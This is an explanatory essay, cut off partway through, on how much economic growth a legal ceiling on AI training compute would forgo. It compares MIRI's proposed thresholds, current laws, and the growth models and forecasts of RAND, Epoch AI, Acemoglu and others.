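# The economic cost of a ceiling on AI training compute, and whether to raise it tenfold

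## What a training-compute ceiling is and what its cost would mean

A training-compute ceiling is a law that forbids training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Supporters fear that future AI systems could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and they have proposed ceilings to stop developers from building such systems. A ceiling might also slow economic growth, but economists and AI researchers disagree about how much. No country is known to have enacted one, so there is no national example to study. Every estimate of the cost compares an economy with a ceiling to one without, and at least one of the two is hypothetical.

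### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. In pre-training, developers run a huge and varied dataset through the model and adjust the numbers so that its predictions improve. In post-training, they train the resulting model further, on narrower data or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning), to improve its skills or change its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model for its users, and a ceiling on training compute does not limit it. A single request takes far less computation than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that requests to a popular system can add up to many times its training compute.

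Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Total FLOP measure how much computation a run used, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. The totals are so large that people usually write them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 with 24 zeros after it, and 10^25 is ten times as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by late 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of that size each month.

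Training compute is counted in different ways, so a developer could be over a legal limit by one method and under it by another. Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. By that count, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more to develop GPT-5 if the experiments are included. The European Union's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including what is used to generate artificial training data. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes fine-tuning (a form of post-training) and doesn't adjust for the precision of the arithmetic, so a low-precision multiplication counts the same as a high-precision one.

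The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, has drafted an international agreement that includes a ceiling on training compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the usual reasons for counting FLOP, even though the worry is about what models can do. Developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain, but they can estimate the FLOP before they start. Outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. FLOP also rises with training cost, and a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, far more than hobbyists would spend. FLOP is also roughly correlated with capability.

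A ceiling fixed in FLOP does not hold capability fixed unless progress in methods also stops. Better algorithms and better data produce a stronger model from the same FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and its staff think the recent fall has been much faster.

### Forbidding and reporting

Most laws that mention FLOP set a reporting threshold, not a ceiling. A developer who goes above the threshold may still train the model but takes on extra duties, such as testing it and disclosing the results. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks". *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the thresholds in California and New York at 10^26. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.) The first such threshold anywhere was in President Biden's executive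 order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. A reporting threshold adds compliance costs to each large run, which goes ahead if it is worth the extra money, whereas a ceiling prevents the run altogether.

MIRI's agreement uses both. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must declare the run, obtain approval in advance and accept monitoring. Below 10^22, anyone may train freely. People may keep using models that predate the agreement, including those far above the ceiling, and may post-train them up to the 10^23 limit. That provision has a large effect on the economic cost, because no business has to switch off a system it already relies on.

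*Article IV*, draft treaty language from If Anyone Builds It, uses the same numbers and adds a procedure for approving training runs. An international agency has 30 days to respond to a declared run and can extend that deadline. If it doesn't respond in time, the run is approved. Two thirds of the agency's executive council can authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The agency's technical secretariat can also change the limits, so a tenfold increase would not need a new treaty.

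Post-training has a separate limit because the way models improve has changed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computation when it answers. More computation in initial training still helps. MIRI's limits cover both initial training and post-training, but they don't cap how much computation a permitted model may use per answer.

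### Where the numbers lie

The table compares the thresholds with some well-known models on one scale. MIRI supplied the figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The figure of about 10^27 for the leading models of late 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), a report on one of the disputes over where to set a US threshold. Epoch AI estimated the other model figures.

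| FLOP | Rule that starts here | Models at or somewhat above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI: declaration, approval and monitoring | |
| 10^23 | MIRI: ban on post-training | AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero (2017), the first to pass it |
| 10^24 | MIRI: ban on training | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 | EU: extra duties. Sanders–Casar bill: pause | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
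| 10^26 | California and New York: extra duties | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |
| 10^27 | | Leading models of late 2026, approximately |

The model figures are uncertain because many developers do not publish theirs. Epoch AI inferred some of them from test scores, and in cases where it could check this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The rows in the table are a factor of ten apart, so an error of that size does not change the overall picture. The 10^27 in the bottom row is less certain, because the largest run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

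MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 is about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. Raising it tenfold would bring it to 10^25, the EU's reporting threshold, which is still less than half of what GPT-4 used and a hundredth of what the leading models use now. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 17 months. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year produces a tenfold gain in a little over two years. Still, a developer with good methods can do a lot between 10^24 and 10^25. DeepSeek-R1 used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and MIRI still classes it as a near-frontier model.

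### Proposals and laws

A 2023 draft treaty had a global compute cap as its main provision and called for negotiations on an agency to enforce it. MIRI's version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

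Among national bills, the closest to a ceiling is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new federal department had its staff and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build such systems. The pause is a ceiling with an uncertain end date, so its economics differ from those of a permanent one.

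The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December 2026, would let a US government agency require companies to stay within limits on the inputs to frontier development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Compute is one such input, so the agency could impose something close to a ceiling without Congress choosing a number. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence, but it is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

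### Cost as the gap between two paths

The cost of a ceiling is the difference between the path output follows under the ceiling and the path it would have followed without it. Economists call the second path the counterfactual. Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year.

An estimate of what a ceiling like MIRI's would cost should compare the larger models it rules out with the models people would still have, which are the existing ones and whatever developers can still achieve below the ceiling. Comparing a world with AI to a world without it would overstate the cost. MIRI's agreement also restricts AI research, so the whole package would cost more than its ceiling alone. Multiplying the first year's loss by ten would not give the loss over a decade, because the gap in compute grows. If the frontier is a thousand times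 above the ceiling now and keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 25,000 times above in two years.

Suppose an economy produces 100 this year and would grow at 3 per cent a year without a ceiling and 2 per cent with one, both rates being invented for illustration. After 20 years, its output would be about 181 without the ceiling (100 × 1.03^20) and about 149 with it (100 × 1.02^20). People under the ceiling would be much richer than they were, but their economy would be 18 per cent smaller than it would have been without the ceiling. This loss from slower growth keeps widening for as long as the two rates differ.

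If the ceiling lasts only five years, the economy grows at 2 per cent for those five years and at 3 per cent for the next fifteen, and reaches 172. That is about 5 per cent short of 181, which puts the economy about 20 months behind. If both economies carry on growing at 3 per cent, the gap stays at 5 per cent for ever. Economists would call this a lower level of output, because the growth rate has recovered but output remains below where it would have been without the ceiling.

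Even that may overstate the harm of a delay. AI might offer only enough improvements for 20 years of faster growth. Then the economy without a ceiling grows at 3 per cent for 20 years and drops back to 2, while the delayed economy starts its 20 years of faster growth five years later. In year 25 both stand at 199, and the only loss is the income that people went without in the meantime. So whether a temporary ceiling lowers output permanently depends on whether AI raises growth indefinitely or raises output only once, which the ceiling does not determine.

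To add up losses from different years, economists convert each one to its present value, which is what a future gain or loss is worth today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss of 103 next year counts as 100 now. At that rate, the shortfalls over 20 years add up to about 192 under the lasting ceiling, nearly two years of the economy's present output, and to about 86 under the five-year ceiling with growth at 3 per cent afterwards. The choice of discount rate matters a lot, since at 7 per cent the 192 falls to 117.

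The same loss can therefore appear in a headline as one percentage point of growth, 18 per cent of GDP, or almost twice the national income. All three are honest, but they are easy to confuse, and readers need to convert estimates to the same measure before comparing them.

### From FLOP to GDP

An estimate of the GDP lost to a limit in FLOP must account for four steps. Training compute produces capability, people use that capability to get tasks done, this raises productivity, and higher productivity raises GDP.

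Researchers have measured the first link well only for "loss", the amount of error in a model's predictions on data it has not seen. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, show that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Customers pay for capabilities, however, and these improve much less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may be right, but customers often need a fully correct answer, since a nearly correct sum is of little use. If economic value also rises in jumps, the step from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP could be worth very little or a great deal, and the smooth loss curve would not show which. Scaling laws also hold algorithms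 and data constant, but both will change over the ten or twenty years that matter for growth.

The second link, from capability to tasks done, is probably the worst measured of the four. A model that can draft a contract does no legal work until a firm adopts it, checks its output and reorganises around it. Uptake varies widely even where similar models are available. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. Surveys can count the users of existing models, but they can't measure uptake of the models that matter for the cost of a ceiling, because those models do not exist.

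For the third link, economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A simple rule is that TFP rises by the share of the economy's costs that AI affects, multiplied by the percentage saving on those costs. If AI takes over tasks that make up 10 per cent of all costs and does them 20 per cent more cheaply, TFP rises by about 2 per cent. Experiments can measure the saving on a particular task quite well. The share is harder to know in advance, and the rule works poorly for new drugs and scientific discoveries, because they are not cheaper versions of anything the economy already produces.

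The last link, from TFP to output, is the most settled. Growth in output equals growth in TFP plus the contributions of additional capital and labour. Higher productivity also makes investment more profitable, so in the textbook growth model, with a third of income going to the owners of capital, a 2 per cent rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 3 per cent. Economists seldom dispute this calculation, though they disagree about how quickly output rises.

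The errors in the four links multiply. If each link were uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors were independent, the final answer would typically be off by a factor of four. An estimate that a ceiling would cost 3 per cent of GDP would then be compatible with a true cost of 0.75 per cent or 12 per cent.

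## The view that a ceiling would forgo very large growth

People who expect a ceiling to be very costly usually start with the sources of growth. More machines make an economy richer for a while, but each extra machine adds less than the one before, so lasting growth in income per person depends on new ideas. Researchers produce these ideas, which seem to be getting harder to find. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, draws this point from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the research workforce must keep growing just to hold growth steady. But the supply of people to recruit is limited, and US population growth will probably slow from about 0.7 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent by 2045. On this view, the number of human researchers limits how fast rich economies can grow.

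AI could remove that limit, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Suppose AI systems could do expert-level AI research for about what today's systems cost to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that a single leading developer's computers could then support the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers. These companies currently employ thousands of researchers. Many of the extra researchers would duplicate each other's work, so progress would speed up by a much smaller factor than the number of researchers. The speedup could still be large, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers today.

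A single jump in the number of researchers would not keep growth accelerating, though. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI has to keep getting cheaper to run, so that the number of AI researchers keeps rising as a human population would. It also has to keep getting more capable, because otherwise the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit growth. If developers need larger training runs to make models more capable, a ceiling might leave the world with plenty of cheap AI workers but with growth still limited by those human tasks.

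Small differences in growth then compound, so even a modest acceleration would matter a great deal after a few decades.

Economists who accept most of this argument still disagree about timing. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), thinks it distinctly possible that AI will lift US growth above its 150-year average of about 2 per cent a year. But he expects "weak links", the steps that machines still can't do, to delay the large gains. In every scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), explosive growth takes decades to arrive. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

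### Tool World and Agent World

Economists do not appear to have published a model of how a FLOP ceiling would affect growth. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (September 2026), Charlie_Guthmann was still asking for a good analysis of what stopping or slowing frontier training would forgo. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) attempts one directly but informally, and assumes that growth would climb to 30 per cent a year by 2040 without a pause. Sytsma's report is the closest published estimate, although it is about how much autonomy AI should have.

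Sytsma compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, work without supervision and multiply. The two production functions (formulas for how much an economy makes from its inputs) show the difference:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and α is 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, each of which adds as much to the workforce as ω human workers, where ω is between 1 and 10.

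AI also adds to research. Technology improves faster when more researchers work on it and more slowly as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers work alongside human ones, and each is equivalent to between 1 and 20 human researchers. The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware. The economy invests between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP in hardware each year, and the price of hardware falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also allows each unit of hardware to support more agents.

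Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). Both worlds start from the same economy in 2025 and run to 2045.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
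| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6 points. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because the agents are inefficient and short of hardware. At the other extreme, Agent World leads by more than 10 points a year.

Sytsma puts the 2045 ratio of Agent World's economy to the other economy at about 3.6 in the key findings, "nearly four times" in the preface, roughly three in the conclusion and 3.55 in the results table. A steady gap of 3.8 percentage points in annual growth would produce a ratio of only about 2.1 (1.038^20). The 3.6 is higher because Sytsma averaged the 2045 ratios themselves, and a few explosive runs raise that average far more than they raise the average growth rate.

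To illustrate the effect, suppose nine of ten runs have a gap of 2.6 points and the tenth has a gap of 14.6. The mean gap is 3.8 and the median 2.6, as in the report. After 20 years, the ratio is about 1.7 in each of the nine runs and about 15 in the tenth, so the average is 3.0, and half of the total comes from the tenth run. In a typical run of Sytsma's model, then, Agent World ends up about 1.7 times as large as Tool World. That would still be an extraordinary difference for 20 years, but it is less than half the headline ratio.

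The explosive runs are those in which AI takes over research almost completely. When agents make up 90 per cent or more of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 is enormous, though the report again gives several figures for it (over 15 points, at least 25 and over 30). The advantage is marginal when agents make up less than a quarter. Which group a run falls into depends mainly on how many agents a unit of hardware can support, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000 because there is no direct evidence about it. The 3.8 points are therefore an average over Sytsma's chosen ranges, and different ranges could change it substantially.

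### What the gap is worth today

Sytsma estimates the cost of giving up Agent World by calculating how much extra value Tool World would have to offer, for example through greater safety, for a planner to be indifferent between the two. With a discount rate of 8 per cent, this is 10 to 23 per cent of the present value of Tool World's output up to 2045, or 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP. These are totals for the whole 20 years, not annual losses. At the size of the US economy in 2025, the lower figure is about $32 trillion.

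The lower figure belongs to the most risk-averse planner because such a planner gives little weight to the few runs in which people become extremely rich, and those runs supply much of Agent World's advantage. Sytsma is surprised that the threshold is so low in a model designed to emphasize the economic upside, since preventing extinction would plausibly be worth far more than a year or so of GDP.

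The estimated cost is low partly because most of the gain arrives late and is therefore heavily discounted. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a gain in 2045 counts for about a fifth of its size. If the two economies grew steadily at their median rates, 4.6 and 2.0 per cent, the shortfall over 20 years would be worth about 3.0 times current GDP at a discount rate of 8 per cent and about 5.5 times at 3 per cent. The estimate also depends on the horizon, and the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP when Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue after 2045.

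For a temporary ceiling, Sytsma's estimate of the value of bringing the takeoff forward by one year is more useful. In the median run, again at 8 per cent, this is worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP, or roughly 5 per cent of a year's GDP for each month. A ceiling that delayed the takeoff by a year would cost about as much, if the economy then followed the same path a year late. Even within the model, the estimate ranges from 20 per cent of GDP at the 5th percentile to 380 per cent at the 95th.

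### Why a ceiling is different from Tool World

Most of the report's assumptions favour Agent World. It assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and that workers who lose their jobs find something else useful to do or enjoy their leisure, without a slump or political backlash. It sets no explicit limit on electricity. It also assumes that agents can replace people perfectly, although Sytsma notes that studies of current AI suggest people and AI work better together. If that stayed true, the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too. Sytsma therefore describes the results as an upper bound.

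The gap also follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. Human population limits growth in Tool World by construction, and Agent World removes that limit, so Sytsma calls the faster growth "unsurprising". The simulations estimate how much removing the limit would be worth if AI can remove it, but they don't provide evidence that it can.

A FLOP ceiling would restrict the size of training runs but leave people free to use smaller models as autonomously as they like, whereas Tool World limits what AI may do on its own and lets companies train models of any size. Even MIRI's agreement would leave existing autonomous agents in use. Sytsma's model doesn't include training runs. Its hardware is for running agents, so a ceiling wouldn't directly change any number in it.

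Developers would also keep improving their methods under the ceiling. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists past algorithmic innovations and estimates how many of them developers could have found under a compute cap. A cap at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half. This count doesn't show that the remaining half would have delivered half the benefit, and MIRI's agreement would restrict research as well as compute. But the result suggests that agents could keep getting better under a ceiling, which cannot happen in Tool World.

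So the cost of a ceiling could be anywhere from a small part of Sytsma's gap to nearly all of it. If models below the ceiling became good enough to do most research, the world would get most of Agent World's growth anyway. If they could do only a quarter of research, the sharp threshold in Sytsma's results implies that people would miss almost all of the gain.

### GATE and the split between training and inference

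Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes training runs, which makes it more useful than a model without them for estimating a ceiling's effects. It links computing power to the share of human work that AI can do, and that share to world output. It treats training as a fixed cost, because developers pay once for a model and can then copy it freely. Inference is a running cost, which users pay each time they run the model. Training mainly determines which tasks AI can do, while inference determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.

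Extra inference can make up for some missing training, since a smaller model can spend longer on a problem or try many answers. In GATE, multiplying inference by ι has the same effect on capability as multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), where m is between about 1 and 2. With m at 2, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference can do tasks that would otherwise need a model trained with 10^25, but those tasks then cost 100 times as much to run. A single technique can usually replace only one or two factors of ten in training compute, and all of them together rarely replace more than a few. Beyond that, automating a task requires training a larger model.

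Between the point where automation takes off and the point where it is complete, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase automates the same additional share. If the two points are five tenfold increases apart, raising a ceiling tenfold within that range would automate another fifth of the tasks that remained when automation took off. If both the old and new ceilings are below the point where automation takes off, raising the ceiling would automate nothing more. Epoch AI treats the distance between the two points as very uncertain.

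All of this is measured in effective compute, which is FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. Epoch AI uses estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which is slower than the threefold annual fall that MIRI cites. Even at the slower pace, a fixed legal ceiling would allow ten times as much effective compute after about two and a half to four and a half years.

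A ceiling that still stopped automation partway would be very expensive in GATE. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back output even if there is plenty of another, and adding digital workers to tasks that AI already does would raise output by less and less. Epoch AI found that growth during the period of automation was 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 per cent, or 6 to 60 per cent a year. Losing even part of that growth would be a much larger loss than the gap in the RAND report.

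However, there are good reasons not to use those growth rates as the counterfactual. GATE assumes that every task can eventually be automated and that AI without a body can replace people in all of them. With the default settings, the model economy immediately devotes 20 per cent of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. With a ceiling, the model economy would probably have more to consume in its early years, because there would be less reason to invest so much in AI. On the other hand, GATE leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the results depend on the assumptions and that the quantitative predictions are unreliable.

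Epoch AI lists caps on large training runs among the policies that GATE can simulate, but doesn't appear to have published results from such a simulation. Comparing a simulation with a cap to one without would give the most direct estimate of a ceiling's cost that existing models could provide, although the estimate would have all the problems described above.

### What spending on data centres implies

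Companies' very large investments in AI provide a different kind of evidence. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35290) examines how productive AI must have become for those investments to make sense. It covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022.

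They assume that a quarter of this kind of capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year and that the 2022 investment only replaced it, so the firms must have owned about $620 billion of it. In their model, a company whose capital becomes M times as productive wants M times as much of it. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the firms would then pay for:

- the expansion itself, 620 × (M − 1)
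- one year of replacements for the old stock, 155
- three years of replacements for the larger stock, 465 × M

Actual and projected investment over those years is $2,452 billion. Setting the sum equal to that makes M about 2.7.

Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is estimated spending for 2027, and none of the firms had issued formal guidance for that year. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, the same formula would give about 2.4, so the result doesn't depend on that one year.

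A larger problem is that investors can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter accept that their method measures the productivity gain that managers believe has happened, and that this belief could be a bubble. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers turned out to need. The five firms may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win the same customers. To test this, Wachter and Wachter treated each firm as if it expected to be the sole survivor, and still got productivity gains from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Rivalry alone therefore need not explain the spending, but the five firms can't all be the sole survivor, so some of the capital could still be wasted. The method could also underestimate the gain, because firms that want to protect a monopoly would invest less than the gain justifies.

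Even if the 2.7-fold jump is right, it applies only to the AI sector, which accounted for about 3 per cent of output before the boom. That jump alone adds about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. The paper's much larger figures come from further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assign a 50 per cent chance to another jump in each of two years, which they chose because it represents the greatest uncertainty. One more jump would bring the cumulative gain to about 20 per cent of GDP, and two would bring it to 58 per cent.

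In the paper's account, the original productivity gain came before 2024, so people could keep it under a ceiling by using the models they already have. Only the later jumps might need larger training runs. If all the later jumps did, and a ceiling prevented those jumps, expected GDP at the end of the decade would be about 16 per cent lower (105 instead of 126, where 100 is the economy before the boom). That would be a very large loss for so short a period. But this estimate depends on the assumed 50 per cent, and the spending data can't be used to confirm that the jumps would need larger training runs, because they combine training with inference and include Amazon's warehouses.

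### Delayed medicine and longer poverty

GDP leaves out much of what people hope to get from AI. Wachter and Wachter report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress decades of scientific progress into years. If he is right about medicine, and a five-year ceiling delays a treatment that would save a million people a year, five million people would die who would otherwise have lived. An economy can sometimes catch up after a delay, but those deaths could not be reversed.

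The argument about poverty has the same structure, and there is some historical support for it. Figures that Wachter and Wachter compiled show income per person rising about 13-fold in South Korea between 1960 and 1990 and about tenfold in China between 1990 and 2020. Growth on that scale changes almost everything about a poor person's life, and children who grow up before it arrives spend their whole childhood without its benefits. If AI could bring similar growth to countries that are still poor, a ceiling would make some of the world's poorest people wait for it, mostly to reduce a risk that richer countries created.

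Sytsma raises a milder form of this argument, that constraining AI might sacrifice transformative benefits in health care and science, and answers that Tool World would still have significant productivity gains from AI. The same answer applies to a ceiling, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. The council in *Article IV* could also make exceptions for medical technology. Even if a larger model found new drugs faster, they would still need clinical trials, which take time.

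The reply to the argument about poverty is, if anything, stronger. South Korea and China grew so fast largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and a ceiling would not stop poor countries from doing the same with existing AI. Faster growth at the frontier might not reach poor countries anyway. Sytsma's model uses US data to represent rich economies and has no trade between countries. Sytsma also warns that if a few owners captured the gains, inequality could worsen even as output rose.

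None of this refutes the medical argument. If some treatments depend on models above the ceiling, and the council is slow to approve them, people will die who could have lived. Supporters of a ceiling have to argue that the catastrophe they fear would kill many more, including the same patients. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to model how long a delay would be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that waiting would not reduce it, will find even a short delay hard to defend.

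## The view that a ceiling would cost little in the next decade

Many economists expect AI to add far less to growth over the next ten years than it does in RAND's simulations of Agent World, and some expect it to add almost nothing. If they are right, a ceiling can't reduce growth much in that time, because it can only remove gains that AI would otherwise have brought. It wouldn't remove all of those gains, since people would keep the models they already have.

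### The task-based formula

The best-known low forecast is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025). The paper uses a fuller version of the rule that the rise in TFP equals the share of costs AI affects multiplied by the saving on those costs.

Suppose an economy spends 100 on producing its GDP, and 5 of that goes on tasks that AI makes 15 per cent cheaper. The same GDP now costs 99.25. The economy can use the 0.75 it has saved to produce more, so its TFP rises by about 0.75 per cent. With many tasks, the savings add up:

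TFP gain = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + …

Here s is a task's share of GDP and c is the proportion by which AI cuts its cost. The sum equals the GDP share of all affected tasks times the average saving on them, which is a version of Hulten's theorem. Firms will also rearrange their work around the cheaper tasks, but the formula can leave that out because a firm that already minimizes its costs gains almost nothing from a small rearrangement. The formula is only an approximation when the savings are large.

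Nobody can observe either number directly, so Acemoglu calculates each as the product of two others. The affected share is the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI multiplied by the fraction of those tasks in which using AI would be profitable. The average saving is the saving on labour multiplied by labour's share of the cost.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page last updated in November 2026, sets the two calculations side by side:

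- Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years
- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 per cent over ten years

Acemoglu's figures imply about 0.07 percentage points of extra total factor productivity growth a year, and Aghion and Bunel's imply about 0.68. Once investment had adjusted, GDP would be about 1 per cent higher on Acemoglu's figures and about 10 per cent higher on Aghion and Bunel's. The tenfold difference is the product of three smaller differences, of 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times.

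Estimates of the exposed share differ because researchers define exposure differently. A figure of 20 per cent comes from asking, for each task, whether a language model could save a lot of time. The 60 per cent figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study measured a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar.

Estimates of the profitable fraction all start from one study of computer vision, which found that US firms would profit from using AI in only 23 per cent of the tasks where they could use it. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22 per cent cheaper each year, which raises the fraction to about 50 per cent. Their approach seems more reasonable, since keeping 23 per cent amounts to assuming that AI will get no cheaper to use in ten years.

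The estimates of labour savings come from a handful of experiments. Acemoglu averages a 40 per cent gain for analysts and a 14 per cent gain for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent, which Acemoglu had rejected because it tested too narrow a task. They also use a later, higher figure for customer service.

Aghion and Bunel get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by taking the lowest and highest plausible values of each input. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points, which is in the lower half of that range.

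### What the formula implies for a ceiling

The experiments behind both forecasts date from 2023 or earlier, so they measured what AI of that time could do. A ceiling like MIRI's would leave those models in use and wouldn't stop computing from getting cheaper, which raises the profitable fraction in Aghion and Bunel's version. People under a ceiling could therefore get most of the 0.66 per cent gain, and perhaps most of the 6.8 per cent. On this reading, a ceiling would cost little even if the higher forecast is correct.

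But the same fact makes the formula weak evidence about a ceiling's cost. That cost depends on the extra savings from larger models, which nobody has measured.

Three scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, which MIT Stone Center lists with the other forecasts, give a rough idea of how large that difference could be. They raise TFP by 0.7 per cent (modest), 3.1 per cent (substantial) or 13.4 per cent (extreme) over the six years to 2030. If a ceiling kept an economy in the modest scenario instead of the substantial one, TFP in 2030 would be about 2 per cent lower. If it kept the economy out of the extreme one, the loss would be about 11 per cent. Korinek and colleagues did not design the scenarios for this comparison, and the inputs that MIT Stone Center lists do not include training compute. Still, the view that a ceiling would cost little depends on TFP being similar with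 and without it, and a low estimate for AI of the 2023 kind doesn't establish that.

### Weak links

The formula describes savings on a small part of the economy. Jones's argument about weak links goes further. He predicts that growth would stay modest for a long time even if AI became unlimited at the tasks it does. For example, the computer on an economist's desk is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but economists aren't 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

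Jones illustrates this with two tasks that are both essential, so that output is proportional to their harmonic mean. Take a firm that drafts and checks reports and spends equally on both:

Output = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/C)

D is the amount of drafting and C the amount of checking, and both start at 1. Suppose AI takes over the drafting.

| Drafting | Checking | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
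| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4.00 |

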